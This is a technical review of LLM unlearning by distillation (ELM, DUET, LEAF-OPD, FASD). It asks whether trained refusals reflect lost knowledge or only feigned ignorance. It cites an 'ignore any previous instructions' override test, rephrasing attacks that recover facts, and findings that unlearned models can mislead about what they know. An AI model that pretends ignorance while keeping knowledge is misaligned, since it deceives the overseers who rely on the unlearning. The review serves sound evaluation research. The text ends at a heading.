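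When GPT-4.1 was prompted to write the next remark as a novice, its remarks were too long and too coherent. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model began a complete worked solution. The extra information made its remarks follow even more smoothly from what came before, unlike the students' remarks. The dataset is small, and the prompt was deliberately brief, so a more detailed description of a novice might have worked better.

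A model also seems to keep its internal representation of the facts when it plays a role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used linear probes to track which statements a model represents as true. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denies knowing about DNA, but prompts like this barely changed the representation. An erasure student trains only on the teacher's output, but the teacher's internal states can still influence that output.

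Leakage isn't inevitable, however. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models playing characters who overhear a secret in a language they don't understand. The secret affected what the character said in many models, but not in most of the proprietary ones. For Gemma-4-31B, the leak was 51 percentage points with one prompt layout and at most 4 with another. The secret was in the prompt, and information there may be easier to ignore than information learned in training.

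### What the student inherits

A student that copies its prompted teacher perfectly also copies any knowledge of the concept that the teacher leaks. If the teacher gives "Hedwig" a probability of 0.50 and a person who had never heard of the owl would give it 0.05, the student will learn 0.50. Longer training doesn't correct this, because it only brings the student closer to the teacher.

The leak can be much harder to see than this. In an invented example, a question has four options and A is correct. The teacher gives a refusal a probability of 0.95, A a probability of 0.035, and each of the other letters 0.005. A student that copies the teacher will nearly always refuse in conversation, but in a forced-choice test it will pick A every time. A student that refused equally often and divided the remaining 0.05 evenly among the letters would show no preference, but it would incur a KL loss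 of 0.022 for differing from the teacher. Pang and colleagues looked for this kind of preference in teachers used for unlearning.

A student can end up with less knowledge than its teacher shows if training damages the layers it uses to recall facts, but that would be a side effect, because the loss doesn't reward it. Imperfect copying may also leave the student with more knowledge than the teacher shows, since Snell and colleagues' student reproduced only about three quarters of its prompt's effect.

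ELM's ratio target addresses the leak by moving probabilities further than the novice prompt does. In the earlier owl example, the probability of "Hedwig" is 0.50 under the novice prompt, 0.30 with η = 1, and 0.05 with η = 2. If an ignorant person would give "Hedwig" a probability of 0.05, then η = 2 is the right exponent for this fact.

Another fact may need a different exponent. Suppose the name of Hogwarts' headmaster has a probability of 0.80 with no prefix, 0.90 with the expert prefix and 0.85 with the novice prefix, and only one other word could follow. Lowering the name's probability to 0.05 would then take an exponent of about 9. To choose the exponent for each fact, a developer would need the predictions of a model that really didn't know it, which is the model the target was meant to replace. Gandikota and colleagues' single exponent of 500 is far larger than either example needs,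 and it pushes the target to predictions that no real speaker would make.

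## DUET: copying a model that has been told it never knew

Distilled Unlearning from an Efficient Teacher (DUET), which Zhong and colleagues published in January 2026, is a simple use of context distillation for forgetting. An instruction makes the model respond as if it didn't know a subject, and a copy of the model learns to begin its answers the same way without the instruction. DUET's target is the prompted model's own prediction, whereas ELM's target goes far beyond what its novice prompt produces.

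### How the training works

For Harry Potter, Zhong and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, revise the "as if you never knew about it" instruction until it gave stable results. Training takes four steps for each question:

1. The teacher processes the instruction and the question, and computes a logit for every token that could begin its answer.
2. The student processes the question alone and computes its own logits for the same position.
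3. The training program selects the 1,000 tokens with the highest teacher logits.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring the student's logits for those tokens closer to the teacher's.

The Huber loss measures how far apart the logits are. It grows with the square of a small difference but only in proportion to a large one, so a few extreme logits can't dominate. In its usual form, the loss for a difference d is

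h(d) = ½d² if |d| ≤ 1, and |d| − ½ otherwise

In the invented example about Harry's best friend, adding the prompt changed the logit for "Ron" from 3.0 to 0.5, for "Ronald" from 1.3 to 0.2, and for "Tom" from 0.2 to 2.0. The absolute differences are 2.5, 1.1 and 1.8, which give losses of 2.0, 0.6 and 1.3, or 3.9 in total.

Zhong and colleagues match logits rather than probabilities because probabilities show only how tokens compare with one another. Logits add little information, since adding the same number to every logit leaves a model's output unchanged. But the extra information matters when the loss covers only 1,000 of the roughly 128,000 vocabulary tokens, because matching the raw values also fixes the level of those tokens relative to the rest.

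The training set for Harry Potter has 100 questions about the books, without answers, and general questions to protect other knowledge. Together, the questions contain about 2,200 tokens, compared with about 1.4 million in the novels. The teacher also receives the instruction before the general questions. The instruction should have little effect on its answers to them, so the same loss works for both forgetting and retaining.

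| | ELM | DUET |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Novice prompt and expert prompt | One instruction |
| Target | Original prediction × (novice ÷ expert)⁵⁰⁰ | Prompted model's prediction |
| Position trained | Every token of a passage | First token of an answer |
| Harry Potter training text | 3,000 extracts from the novels | 100 questions |

DUET needs no separate loss for fluency because its target is something the prompted model would write. But the student also learns any knowledge that leaks through the instruction, and DUET has no ratio like ELM's to counteract this.

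Zhong and colleagues train only the first token because they expect it to determine most of what follows. When they trained on whole answers at the same learning rate, the model did not forget more, and its MMLU score fell from 61.5 to 55.9. But DUET does not directly train the student on how to continue if something gets it past its usual opening, a weakness that Pang and colleagues examine.

### What the student forgets

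Zhong and colleagues scored answers about Harry Potter with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer, in the same order. If the correct answer is "Hedwig" and the model replies "Harry's owl is called Hedwig", one of the reply's five words matches, but the reply contains the whole correct answer. ROUGE-L combines these two proportions into a score of 33 out of 100. The original model's score of 39.99 therefore doesn't mean it got 40% of the questions right. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B.

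| Model | Harry Potter, 500 questions | General questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.99 | 84.29 | 61.46 |
| Original with the instruction (teacher) | 4.52 | 80.09 | 61.46 |
| DUET | 5.98 | 78.33 | 61.45 |
| Training on written refusals | 37.75 | 75.32 | 60.48 |
| NPO | 26.83 | 69.69 | 54.79 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.87 |

The student reproduces 96% of the instruction's effect, compared with about three quarters in Snell and colleagues' experiments. The MMLU score hardly changes, although answers to general questions get somewhat worse. Other tables in the paper list DUET's Harry Potter score as 4.86 and 6.12 for what appear to be the same settings, so a difference of a point means little. DUET was less effective on two other models, where the score fell from 31.89 to 16.72 (Qwen2.5-3B) and from 50.40 to 24.58 (Mistral-7B).

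A refusal and an uninformed guess both score low because neither contains the correct words. One of the paper's experiments suggests that refusals account for most of the drop. When the researchers matched only the teacher's highest logit instead of 1,000 logits, the Harry Potter score was 5.66, as good as with the full method. One opening token, such as "Unfortunately", contains almost no information about what an uninformed person would say about owls or schools.

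Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the effect extends beyond questions. They gave the model 100 unfinished texts about Harry Potter to continue, and overlap with the correct continuations fell from 26.48 to 7.14. Overlap on general texts also fell, from 65.75 to 55.26, so part of the drop probably reflects poorer continuations in general. A version trained on statements instead of questions did better on both, scoring 1.58 on the Harry Potter texts and 67.19 on the general ones. Its teacher was told to continue the text naturally, avoid any reference to Harry Potter and not mention the request. This comes closer to imitating an ignorant writer, since the teacher has to write an alternative instead of refusing.

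On Zephyr-7B, with 200 training questions per subject, DUET lowered WMDP accuracy from 63.70% to 29.40% in biology and from 43.68% to 26.60% in computer security. MMLU rose slightly, from 58.12% to about 60.6%. ELM had reached similar accuracy on the same model using thousands of texts, although DUET's figures come from a sample of 500 questions. Training on written refusals left biology accuracy at 64.81%.

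These forced-choice results are the best evidence that DUET does more than teach a refusal. Training may have lowered the scores by damaging the model's recall of biology, or by changing only how the model begins a reply to a biology question. The answer letter in a multiple-choice question is normally the first token of the reply, which is where DUET changes the logits. The prompted teacher's score on the same questions would show how much of the drop comes from the instruction alone, but the paper's table of WMDP results omits it.

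### How much the wording matters

To find out which part of the instruction does the work, Zhong and colleagues trained students with four different ones.

| Instruction to the teacher | Harry Potter, 500 questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as if you never knew about the series | 5.98 | 78.33 |
| "Don't answer any question related to Harry Potter" | 10.14 | 81.98 |
| "Do not answer any question" | 25.59 | 50.54 |
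| "Shorten your answer" | 27.58 | 83.50 |

The ban on Harry Potter questions does not mention ignorance, but it produces 88% of the drop seen with the full instruction. A model can obey the ban while retaining full knowledge of the books. The remaining 12% may come from telling the model that it never knew the series, or only from the more careful wording.

The instruction to give shorter answers, which has nothing to do with forgetting, still lowered the score by 12.4 points, more than a third of DUET's drop. ROUGE-L depends on length and phrasing, so a change of style alone can lower it. On the 100 questions in the original benchmark, the same instruction lowered the score by only 3.7 points, which suggests the larger set is more sensitive to style.

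### Telling the model to ignore its instructions

An instruction in a prompt is easy to override. Zhong and colleagues told each model to ignore any previous instructions and asked the 500 questions again. The prompted teacher's score rose from 4.52 to 37.62, close to the original model's. DUET's score rose only from 5.98 to 7.27.

This establishes that the new behaviour is in the weights. A user can't switch it off by cancelling a prompt, which helps developers who deploy the model. However, the test gives very little evidence about whether the knowledge has gone. The student has no earlier instruction to ignore, so it would pass even if it had kept every fact and learned only to refuse. Zhong and colleagues' conference slides describe prompted models as pretending to have unlearned, and interpret this test as showing that a "refusal pattern is embedded in parameters". If the prompted teacher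 is pretending, the student may have learned to do the same.

The paper's appendix contains a harder test. The researchers reworded 100 questions as academic enquiries or requests for help with fan fiction, asked each one ten times, and had another model judge whether the replies revealed the answer. The attack succeeded against DUET 35.62% of the time, which was the lowest rate among four methods but much higher than the ignore-instructions test would suggest.

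The figure is hard to interpret because the appendix has no score for the original model or for one that never learned the books. Gradient ascent scored 39.76%, even though its replies to plain questions had no overlap with the correct answers. Either rewording the questions brings back much of the knowledge, or the judge was lenient. At the least, the result shows that DUET's refusals depend on how a question is phrased.

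Zhong and colleagues did not retrain the student or probe its activations, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell a surface refusal from lost knowledge. They cite *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, which found that further training on general information about Harry Potter could make an unlearned model output memorised passages word for word. A better teacher may not solve this problem, since *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few steps of fine-tuning can undo unlearning even when the student imitates a model that never learned the material.

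### Refusing and not knowing

Refusing is a behavior, while not knowing is a fact about what a model has learned, so the two can occur in any combination. A model that knows the name of Harry's owl may give it or decline, and a model that doesn't know may decline or guess "Max". For unlearning, it is important to compare the two models that decline, because their replies can be identical.

DUET doesn't distinguish between claiming ignorance and refusing to answer. Its stated aim is for the model to refuse clearly and not invent answers, and the paper's example of a good refusal is "I do not have any knowledge regarding this topic". The instructions for WMDP don't mention ignorance. In biology, the teacher is told to refuse for safety reasons, and in computer security it is told to say "I cannot provide information about cybersecurity topics". In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues combined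 three teachers, which they treated as three styles of refusal. One was told to act as if it had never known the books, one to decline politely, and one to refuse as a matter of policy. The combined student forgot less than one trained with the first instruction alone, with a score of 9.77.

The same mixture appears elsewhere in unlearning research. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists "I don't know" replies that include both "I haven't learned about that topic" and "I'm unable to provide an answer to that". A model trained on such a list learns to use the two interchangeably.

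Models may process the two kinds of refusal in similar ways. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared them using 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question was unanswerable because it asked about something that didn't exist, such as an invented person's phone number. Another asked about something real but sensitive, and the other two were harmless, answerable versions of these. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the answerable questions from those for the refused ones to get a direction in the network for each kind of refusal.

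The two directions were very similar, with a cosine similarity that reached 0.70 to 0.79 in six models (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Signals specific to one kind of refusal appeared mainly in later layers. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals for lack of knowledge, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

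Son and colleagues studied ordinary refusals, not unlearned models, so their finding applies to DUET only indirectly. It could still explain why a simple ban worked nearly as well as telling the model it had never known the books. If both instructions activate much the same refusal mechanism, a student trained on the first word of the reply may learn mainly what they share.

One direct check is to make the model answer the questions it refused, as *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) does in a second round. A high rate of correct answers would show that the refusals had hidden knowledge. Forced-choice tests work on the same principle. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* that models trained to refuse can still choose the right answers on such tests.

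### When "I don't know" is only a position on the page

In *Unlearners Can Lie* (May 2026), Gu, Du and colleagues proposed a way to test whether an unlearned model is honest about what it no longer knows. They define an honest model as one that has lost the targeted knowledge, consistently says so, and remains useful and truthful on other subjects. They tested nine existing methods, not including DUET, on WMDP biology. Four of their measures concern the model's admission of ignorance.

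| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Share of open questions that the model declines or says it can't answer |
| Refusal consistency | Share of those refusals that the model maintains when asked whether it is really sure it doesn't know |
| Choose-IDK rate | Share of multiple-choice questions on which the model picks an added fifth option, "I don't know" |
| Choose-other rate | The same share after an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather in California, replaces "I don't know" |

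Together, the last two measures test whether a model picks the fifth option because of its meaning. If it does, it should choose "I don't know" often and the remark about the weather rarely. After unlearning with NPO, Llama-3-8B chose "I don't know" on 71.01% of questions when that was the fifth option, and the weather remark on 71.12% when that was. When Gu and colleagues moved the added option to random positions among the five, NPO's rates fell to 19.24% and 17.65%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

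NPO had apparently taught the model to avoid options A to D, so it chose E. Gu and colleagues also found that the model's first-token prediction was extremely concentrated on a few tokens, the opposite of what one would expect from an uncertain model. The original Llama model, with its knowledge intact, responded more to the meaning of the options, choosing "I don't know" on 12.14% of questions and the irrelevant sentence on 2.36%.

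Training on written refusals failed in a different way. Llama-3-8B kept almost all its biology knowledge, with accuracy falling only from 71.09% to 70.70%. It declined 15% of open questions, but when asked again it declined only about a third of those. It therefore refused about 5% of the questions both times, no more than the original model did.

RMU has the reverse problem. It brings Zephyr-7B's accuracy close to chance, but the model declines only 1.4% of open questions and often makes up an answer. Gu and colleagues added a second stage, called ReVa. They collected the model's activations on 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as the number of neurons in a particular stranger's brain, and trained the RMU model to produce similar activations on biology texts. It then declined 61% of questions, and 45% in both rounds. ReVa alone left accuracy at about 65%, and the model hardly ever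 declined. In a longer test of the combined method, the model declined 64% of questions in the first round but only 25% in the fifth.

The rejection rate doesn't distinguish refusal from ignorance, because the program that detects refusals accepts "I can't answer" as well as "I don't know". A student that had learned DUET's fixed sentence about computer security could therefore get a high rejection rate by stating a policy, and it would probably refuse again if asked again. If its WMDP accuracy were also near 25%, it might be judged honestly ignorant even if its knowledge could still be recovered from the weights.

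Honesty in this sense also differs from resembling a model that never saw the data. Gu and colleagues count an invented answer as dishonest, but a model that has never read Harry Potter may well invent one. A model that says it doesn't know is also honest only if that is true, and DUET's student learns to say so whether or not training has removed the knowledge.

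## LEAF-OPD and FASD: supervising the model on its own answers

DUET trains only the first token of an answer, so its student gets no direct training on how to continue after it starts to give a forgotten fact. Two methods from autumn 2026, LEAF-OPD and Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), train the student on every token of its own answers. With either method, the model almost never gives the forgotten facts when asked the questions used for forgetting. The FASD experiments also measure how much a model can still know after it has learned to say "I don't know".

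### How the teacher scores the student's answers

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own answers, as the newer form of context distillation does. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is how a system chooses its actions. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) includes an early test with a teacher and student of the same size and design. The teacher had extra training on school maths problems and solved 20.5% of them, compared with 14.4% for the student. After distillation, the student did better than its teacher.

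In on-policy self-distillation, a single model fills both roles. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave the teacher a maths problem with its worked solution and gave the student only the problem. The student wrote an attempt. The teacher wrote nothing, but at each position in the attempt it computed its own probabilities for the next token, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them. The loss is

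L(θ) = E [ (1/T) Σₜ KL( q(· | c, x, y_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

Here x is the question, y is the student's answer of T tokens, and y_<t is the part before position t. Unlike the student p_θ, the teacher q also takes the extra text c as input. E is the average over questions and the student's answers.

In unlearning, c is an instruction to withhold knowledge or to act as if it were missing, whereas in maths c adds knowledge. Suppose the student writes "Harry's owl is called Hedwig". The teacher, which has an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter, computes what it would write at each position, given the student's words up to that point. At the first position it may favour "I'm", the start of "I'm sorry", and the student learns to begin that way.

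The training text changes as the student's answers change. A student that has learned to refuse no longer writes "Harry's owl is called", so it gets little training on how to continue those words.

### Two teachers with the same refusal

Pang and colleagues published LEAF-OPD in November 2026. The name stands for "learning to forget from privileged contexts via on-policy distillation", and the privileged context is an instruction given only to the teacher. For TOFU's invented authors, the instruction is to withhold the answer and reply "I'm sorry, I cannot answer that question." On questions about authors the model should remember, the same frozen teacher runs without the instruction.

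One question is about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the forgotten authors, was born. The original model answers, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." Pang and colleagues compared two teachers on this question. Both had an instruction to refuse politely, and both wrote the same refusal. The researchers then had each teacher score the true answer token by token. One teacher's scores counted against the answer throughout, while the other's counted strongly against the first token but soon weakened as more of the answer appeared.

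Refusals rarely begin in the middle of a sentence. After "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in", the most natural continuation is a place. The second teacher still retains the birthplace, so its prediction for the rest of the sentence is close to what it would be without the instruction. Training on this teacher's predictions therefore discourages the student from starting the answer but not from finishing it.

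The Supervision Signal (SS) measures this opposition. For each token yₜ of the true answer, Pang and colleagues compare the teacher's log-probability with and without the instruction:

Δₜ = ln P(yₜ | c, x, y_<t) − ln P(yₜ | x, y_<t)

SS is the average of −Δₜ over a stretch of the answer. SS₁ covers the whole answer and SS₀.₅ only its second half. The researchers call the teacher good if both exceed 1 on average over the training questions. An SS of 1 means the instruction makes a typical token about 2.7 times less likely.

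The table shows the two measures for the Al-Kuwaiti answer, treated as eight tokens, one of which is "Kuwait City". The falls in log-probability are invented. The third teacher really has no knowledge of where Al-Kuwaiti was born.

| Teacher | Fall at "Basil" | Fall at "Kuwait City" | Fall at each other token | SS₁ | SS₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, but goes along with a started answer | 9.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.17 | 0.05 |
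| Refuses at every point | 9.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Doesn't know the birthplace | 0.00 | 2.25 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The first teacher passes the whole-answer test because of a single token, which is why the second half needs its own score. But the ignorant teacher fails both tests. It would lower only the probability of the birthplace, not of "was" or "born", and perhaps not by much, since the surname suggests Kuwait. SS therefore measures how firmly a teacher refuses rather than how ignorant it is, and selecting teachers by SS favours the ones least like an uninformed speaker.

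A teacher's guidance can also fade because the student's text is unfamiliar to it. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied a small reasoning model with a much larger teacher on competition maths. The longer the student's attempt, the less confident the teacher's predictions became, and the less often it could finish the problem correctly. The teacher in the Al-Kuwaiti example, by contrast, becomes confident again because the text leads back to a fact it has learned. In a related result, Zhao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from longer student attempts in their maths experiments. They suggested that late tokens are easy for the teacher to predict once it has so much of the student's text as context.

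### Repairing the teacher

Pang and colleagues fixed a weak teacher with a little fine-tuning before distillation. For TOFU, they trained for three passes on 20 questions about people who are not in the benchmark, each with a made-up answer that gives away the "fact". For the news articles in MUSE, they used 100 records and began half of the forget examples with up to 20 tokens of the article's real continuation, so the model learned to refuse even when part of the text was already there.

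The repaired model then serves as both the frozen teacher and the student's starting point. The repair alone does not make it forget. Without the instruction, repaired Llama-2-7B's answers about forgotten authors still have a ROUGE-L overlap of 93.2 out of 100 with the true answers, compared with 98.5 originally. Distillation lowers the score to 0.3.

The table gives the main results. On TOFU, the model had to forget two authors. RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, has questions about 200 celebrities. Its "other people" are connected with those celebrities. No retrained model exists for RWKU.

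| Test | Original | Retrained without the data | LEAF-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forgotten authors, Llama-2-7B | 98.5 | 40.8 | 0.3 |
| TOFU, other authors, Llama-2-7B | 98.2 | 98.3 | 93.8 |
| TOFU, forgotten authors, Qwen3-8B | 93.3 | 38.6 | 0.3 |
| TOFU, other authors, Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 89.7 | 67.6 |
| RWKU, forgotten celebrities, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.9 | – | 16.0 |
| RWKU, other people, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.6 | – | 77.1 |
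| MUSE, word-for-word recall of forgotten news, Llama-2-7B | 58.4 | 20.8 | 5.2 |
| MUSE, questions on forgotten news, Llama-2-7B | 63.9 | 33.1 | 25.6 |
| MUSE, questions on other news, Llama-2-7B | 55.2 | 55.0 | 32.5 |

Models trained with LEAF-OPD revealed less about the forgotten TOFU authors and RWKU celebrities than models trained with any other method in the study. On RWKU, its score of 16.0 is 34% below the next best method's. It is less good at preserving other knowledge. Qwen3-8B lost about a quarter of its score on the remaining TOFU authors, and Llama-2-7B lost about 40% on the remaining news. LEAF-OPD still counts as successful on MUSE because Pang and colleagues required only a score above zero there.

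A model that never saw the TOFU authors scores about 40 because it guesses in full sentences, which share words with the true answers. The LEAF-OPD model scores 0.3 because it refuses to answer, and an observer could use the refusals to work out which authors the developer had removed.

TOFU also has a test that is harder to pass by refusing to answer. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to supplied true and false answers, and checks whether their distribution matches that of the retrained model. The result, called forget quality, is a p-value, so a value near 1 means no detectable difference and a value below 0.05 usually counts as a clear difference. With two authors to forget, LEAF-OPD scored highest among the unlearning methods, but only 0.014 on Llama-2-7B and 0.097 on Qwen3-8B. Its score on Llama fell to about 10⁻⁹ with 10 authors and about 10⁻¹⁷ with 20.

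Part of this decline comes from the larger number of questions, which makes any difference easier to detect. But NPO scored 0.33 and 0.007 on the same two sets, although it did far more damage to other knowledge. The LEAF-OPD students refuse convincingly, yet their underlying probabilities don't look like those of a model that never learned the facts.

Forget quality can also be misleading on its own. The highest value in the ablations, 0.58, came from a Qwen3-8B student trained without any questions about the people it was supposed to remember. Its general usefulness score had fallen from 0.63 to 0.02.

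The RWKU results varied with how the questions were phrased. The average of 16.0 combines 5.9 on plain questions, 13.1 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 29.2 on questions designed to get around unlearning. The student had learned to reply "I don't know" to any question about the person, but some questions evidently didn't trigger that reply. Pang and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the facts back or probe the student's activations.

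### Which model comes first in the KL divergence

The loss above is forward KL, which puts the teacher first. Pang and colleagues used reverse KL, which puts the student first, in their main experiments and then compared the two. The table shows how much the models' answers overlap with the true answers about the forgotten TOFU authors. The original models scored 98.5 and 93.3.

| Teacher | KL direction | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
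|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | Forward | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Repaired | Reverse | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unrepaired | Forward | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Unrepaired | Reverse | 73.6 | 55.4 |
| Unrepaired, first token only | Forward | 44.9 | 28.8 |
| Unrepaired, first token only | Reverse | 91.7 | 27.0 |

The direction makes little difference with a repaired teacher and a great deal with an unrepaired one. The explanation lies in how strongly each loss pushes on a token's logit. For a token k with student probability p(k) and teacher probability q(k), the gradients are

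Forward: p(k) − q(k)

Reverse: p(k) × [ ln( p(k) / q(k) ) − KL(p ‖ q) ]

Suppose only two tokens can begin the answer. The student gives "Basil" a probability of 0.9999 and "I'm" 0.0001, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The gradient on the logit for "I'm" is −0.99 with forward KL and −0.0014 with reverse KL, about 700 times weaker. A negative gradient means training raises the logit. Reverse KL multiplies each token's gradient by the student's probability for that token, so training hardly raises the logit of a token to which the student gives almost no probability.

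Zhao and colleagues also found that forward KL worked better than reverse KL for maths. With the same amount of training, forward KL raised a small model's score on a competition from 36.7% to 43.9%, while reverse KL raised it to 37.5%.

Based on these figures, the repair seems less essential than the difference between the two teachers suggests. With forward KL, an unrepaired teacher was enough to stop nearly all the true answers, although Qwen3-8B's general usefulness fell further, to 0.54, compared with 0.63 with the repaired teacher. The repair also changes the student's starting weights, and Pang and colleagues did not test a repaired teacher with an unrepaired student, so the improvement under reverse KL may come from the repaired teacher or from the student's changed starting weights.

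Training on the first token alone worked poorly here, although it was enough for DUET. The methods differ in their loss, training settings and models, and no experiment isolates the effect of each difference.

### Forgetting people in pictures

LEAF-OPD and FASD, both from October 2026, apply on-policy self-distillation to models that process images as well as text. Both are tested on MLLMU-Bench, which has 500 invented people, each with a portrait and a biography. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget a few.

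*CUSE* (Ding, Wu et al., 2026) trains a model to stop naming a person but still describe the person's clothes and surroundings. It replaces the face in the picture and any identifying details in the question, then measures how much less likely each token of the student's answer becomes. Tokens that depend on the person's identity get up to three times the weight of others in the forgetting loss. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people fell from 59.2% to 11.2%. With equal weights it fell to 24.0%, and with fixed answers instead of the student's own, only to 57.0%. This is strong evidence that training on the student's own answers matters for how the model behaves. The robustness tests varied the prompts and the sampling of answers but included no further training.

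A prompt alone makes a poor teacher for multimodal models. In *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B three differently worded instructions to withhold information about people in MLLMU-Bench. Overlap with the true answers fell only slightly, from 57.1 to between 45.8 and 53.8. When they combined an instruction with noise added to the image, overlap fell to 10.9. Evidently, the portrait triggers recall of the person even when the model is instructed to withhold information.

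### FASD's honest ignorance and its three channels

FASD comes from a different group, Chen and colleagues, whose warning about models that refuse but still choose the right answers motivates the method. Their goal is honest ignorance, meaning that what the model says about its knowledge matches what it knows. They set three conditions:

- **Suppressed knowledge.** When the model has to choose among listed answers, the order in which it ranks them should give no useful clue to the right one.
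- **Selective refusal.** The model should say that it doesn't know when asked about forgotten people, and answer normally about others.
- **Preserved abilities.** Its performance on everything else should stay about the same.

The first condition also rules out a model that always ranks the right answer last, since anyone could then recover the fact by choosing the least likely option. This condition applies only to the model's output, not its weights.

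FASD tries to meet these conditions with three losses, which Chen and colleagues call channels. The behaviour channel is on-policy self-distillation from an ignorant teacher. The teacher's instruction begins "You have no information about this person and you do not recognize them" and ends by telling the model to reply only that it doesn't know. This comes closer to describing ignorance than LEAF-OPD's ban on TOFU answers does, though it also dictates the reply. The student writes eight answers to each question, and the teacher scores every token.

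Chen and colleagues noticed the same weakness as Pang and colleagues. If the student has already written part of the true answer, the teacher tends to complete it, and copying the teacher would teach the fact again. They therefore set the probability of the target tokens to zero in the teacher's prediction and rescale the rest:

q̃(v) = q(v) / Σ q(u) for a token v that is not blocked, and 0 for a blocked one

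The sum runs over the tokens that are not blocked. The first token of a forgotten name is always blocked. Later tokens are blocked only when the student has just written the preceding part of the name, so ordinary words containing the same tokens stay available. Forward KL can handle a target of zero, but reverse KL would become infinite if the student could still produce any blocked token.

One of the paper's examples is the answer "The person's name is Jasper Norwood." Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the student has written "The person's name is Jasper" and the teacher gives "Norwood" 0.90, "Smith" 0.06 and "Reed" 0.04. Masking sets "Norwood" to zero and rescales "Smith" to 0.60 and "Reed" to 0.40. This keeps the true surname out of the target, but it teaches the student to make up a surname here rather than admit ignorance. The zero is also unrealistic, because a model never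 trained on text about the person would still give "Norwood" a small probability.

The knowledge channel needs no ignorant teacher. It takes the correct answer and lowers the probability of the tokens that carry the fact, here "Jasper Norwood", and leaves "The person's name is" alone. The loss is a form of NPO:

L = −(2/β) Σₜ ln σ(−βρₜ), where ρₜ = ln p_θ(yₜ) − ln p₀(yₜ)

Here p₀ is the original model, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and the sum covers only those tokens. The push on each token has strength 2σ(βρₜ), which starts at 1 and weakens as the token becomes less likely. With the paper's β of 0.4, it falls to about 0.27 once the token is 100 times less likely than at the start. The knowledge channel is therefore an older kind of unlearning, and the behaviour channel supplies the replacement words.

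The retain channel preserves what the model should remember about other people. Its teacher is again the frozen model, but the instruction now contains the correct answer. Training uses four retain questions for every question about a forgotten person.

### What each channel contributes

Chen and colleagues removed one part of FASD at a time on Qwen3-VL-8B, in the setting where 5% of the people are to be forgotten. The model could decline to answer in the standard multiple-choice test, where declining counted as wrong, but not in the forced-choice test. GPT-4o-mini also rated 50 open replies from 0 to 5 on how suitably they declined and, separately, on how well they avoided disclosing the answer. The first row shows the model before unlearning, for which the paper gives no ratings.

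| Version | Standard accuracy (%) | Forced-choice accuracy (%) | Refusal rating | Non-disclosure rating | Accuracy on other people (%) | Wrongly refused questions on other people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.67 | 64.17 | – | – | 59.79 | – |
| Full FASD | 5.00 | 15.83 | 4.42 | 4.90 | 62.33 | 1.16 |
| No knowledge channel | 42.50 | 50.00 | 4.10 | 4.90 | 49.18 | 0.53 |
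| No behaviour channel | 53.33 | 58.33 | 1.09 | 4.88 | 60.17 | 0.00 |
| No masking | 16.67 | 21.67 | 4.50 | 4.90 | 57.04 | 0.42 |
| No retain channel | 3.33 | 8.33 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 100.00 |

Without the knowledge channel, the student learns about the forgotten people only from the ignorant teacher. In open replies, it declines suitably (4.10) and discloses almost nothing (4.90). Yet in the forced-choice test it still picks the right answer half the time, keeping 64% of the original model's advantage over guessing. Some of the lost accuracy may not be forgetting, because accuracy on other people also fell by more than 10 points. For this model and these facts, distilling an ignorance prompt mostly taught the student to imitate ignorance.

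In the next row, with the knowledge channel but no behaviour channel, forced-choice accuracy was 58.33%, only 6 points below the original. The student rarely disclosed a fact in open replies, but it made things up instead of declining. Directly suppressing the words of an answer did little to stop the model from recognising that answer in a list, which complicates the idea that one channel removes knowledge and the other teaches the model how to respond. Accuracy fell below chance only when both channels were used, and the paper doesn't explain why the combination is so much stronger than either channel alone.

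A strong tendency to refuse may interfere with choosing an option. Chen and colleagues ran a control that supports this. They told the original model to reply "I don't know" to every question, and its forced-choice accuracy fell from 64.17% to 43.33% even though its weights hadn't changed. A lower forced-choice score can therefore reflect a change in how the model approaches the question as well as a loss of knowledge.

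The case for masking is also weaker than the paper suggests. Chen and colleagues credit it with making the answers harder to extract, because forced-choice accuracy falls from 21.67% without it to 15.83% with it. But they treat results below chance as a possible clue in their first condition, and 21.67% is closer to chance, which is 25%. The results with and without masking also differ by only 7 of 120 questions. Accuracy on questions about other people was higher with masking, at 62.33% compared with 57.04%.

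### Has FASD erased the facts?

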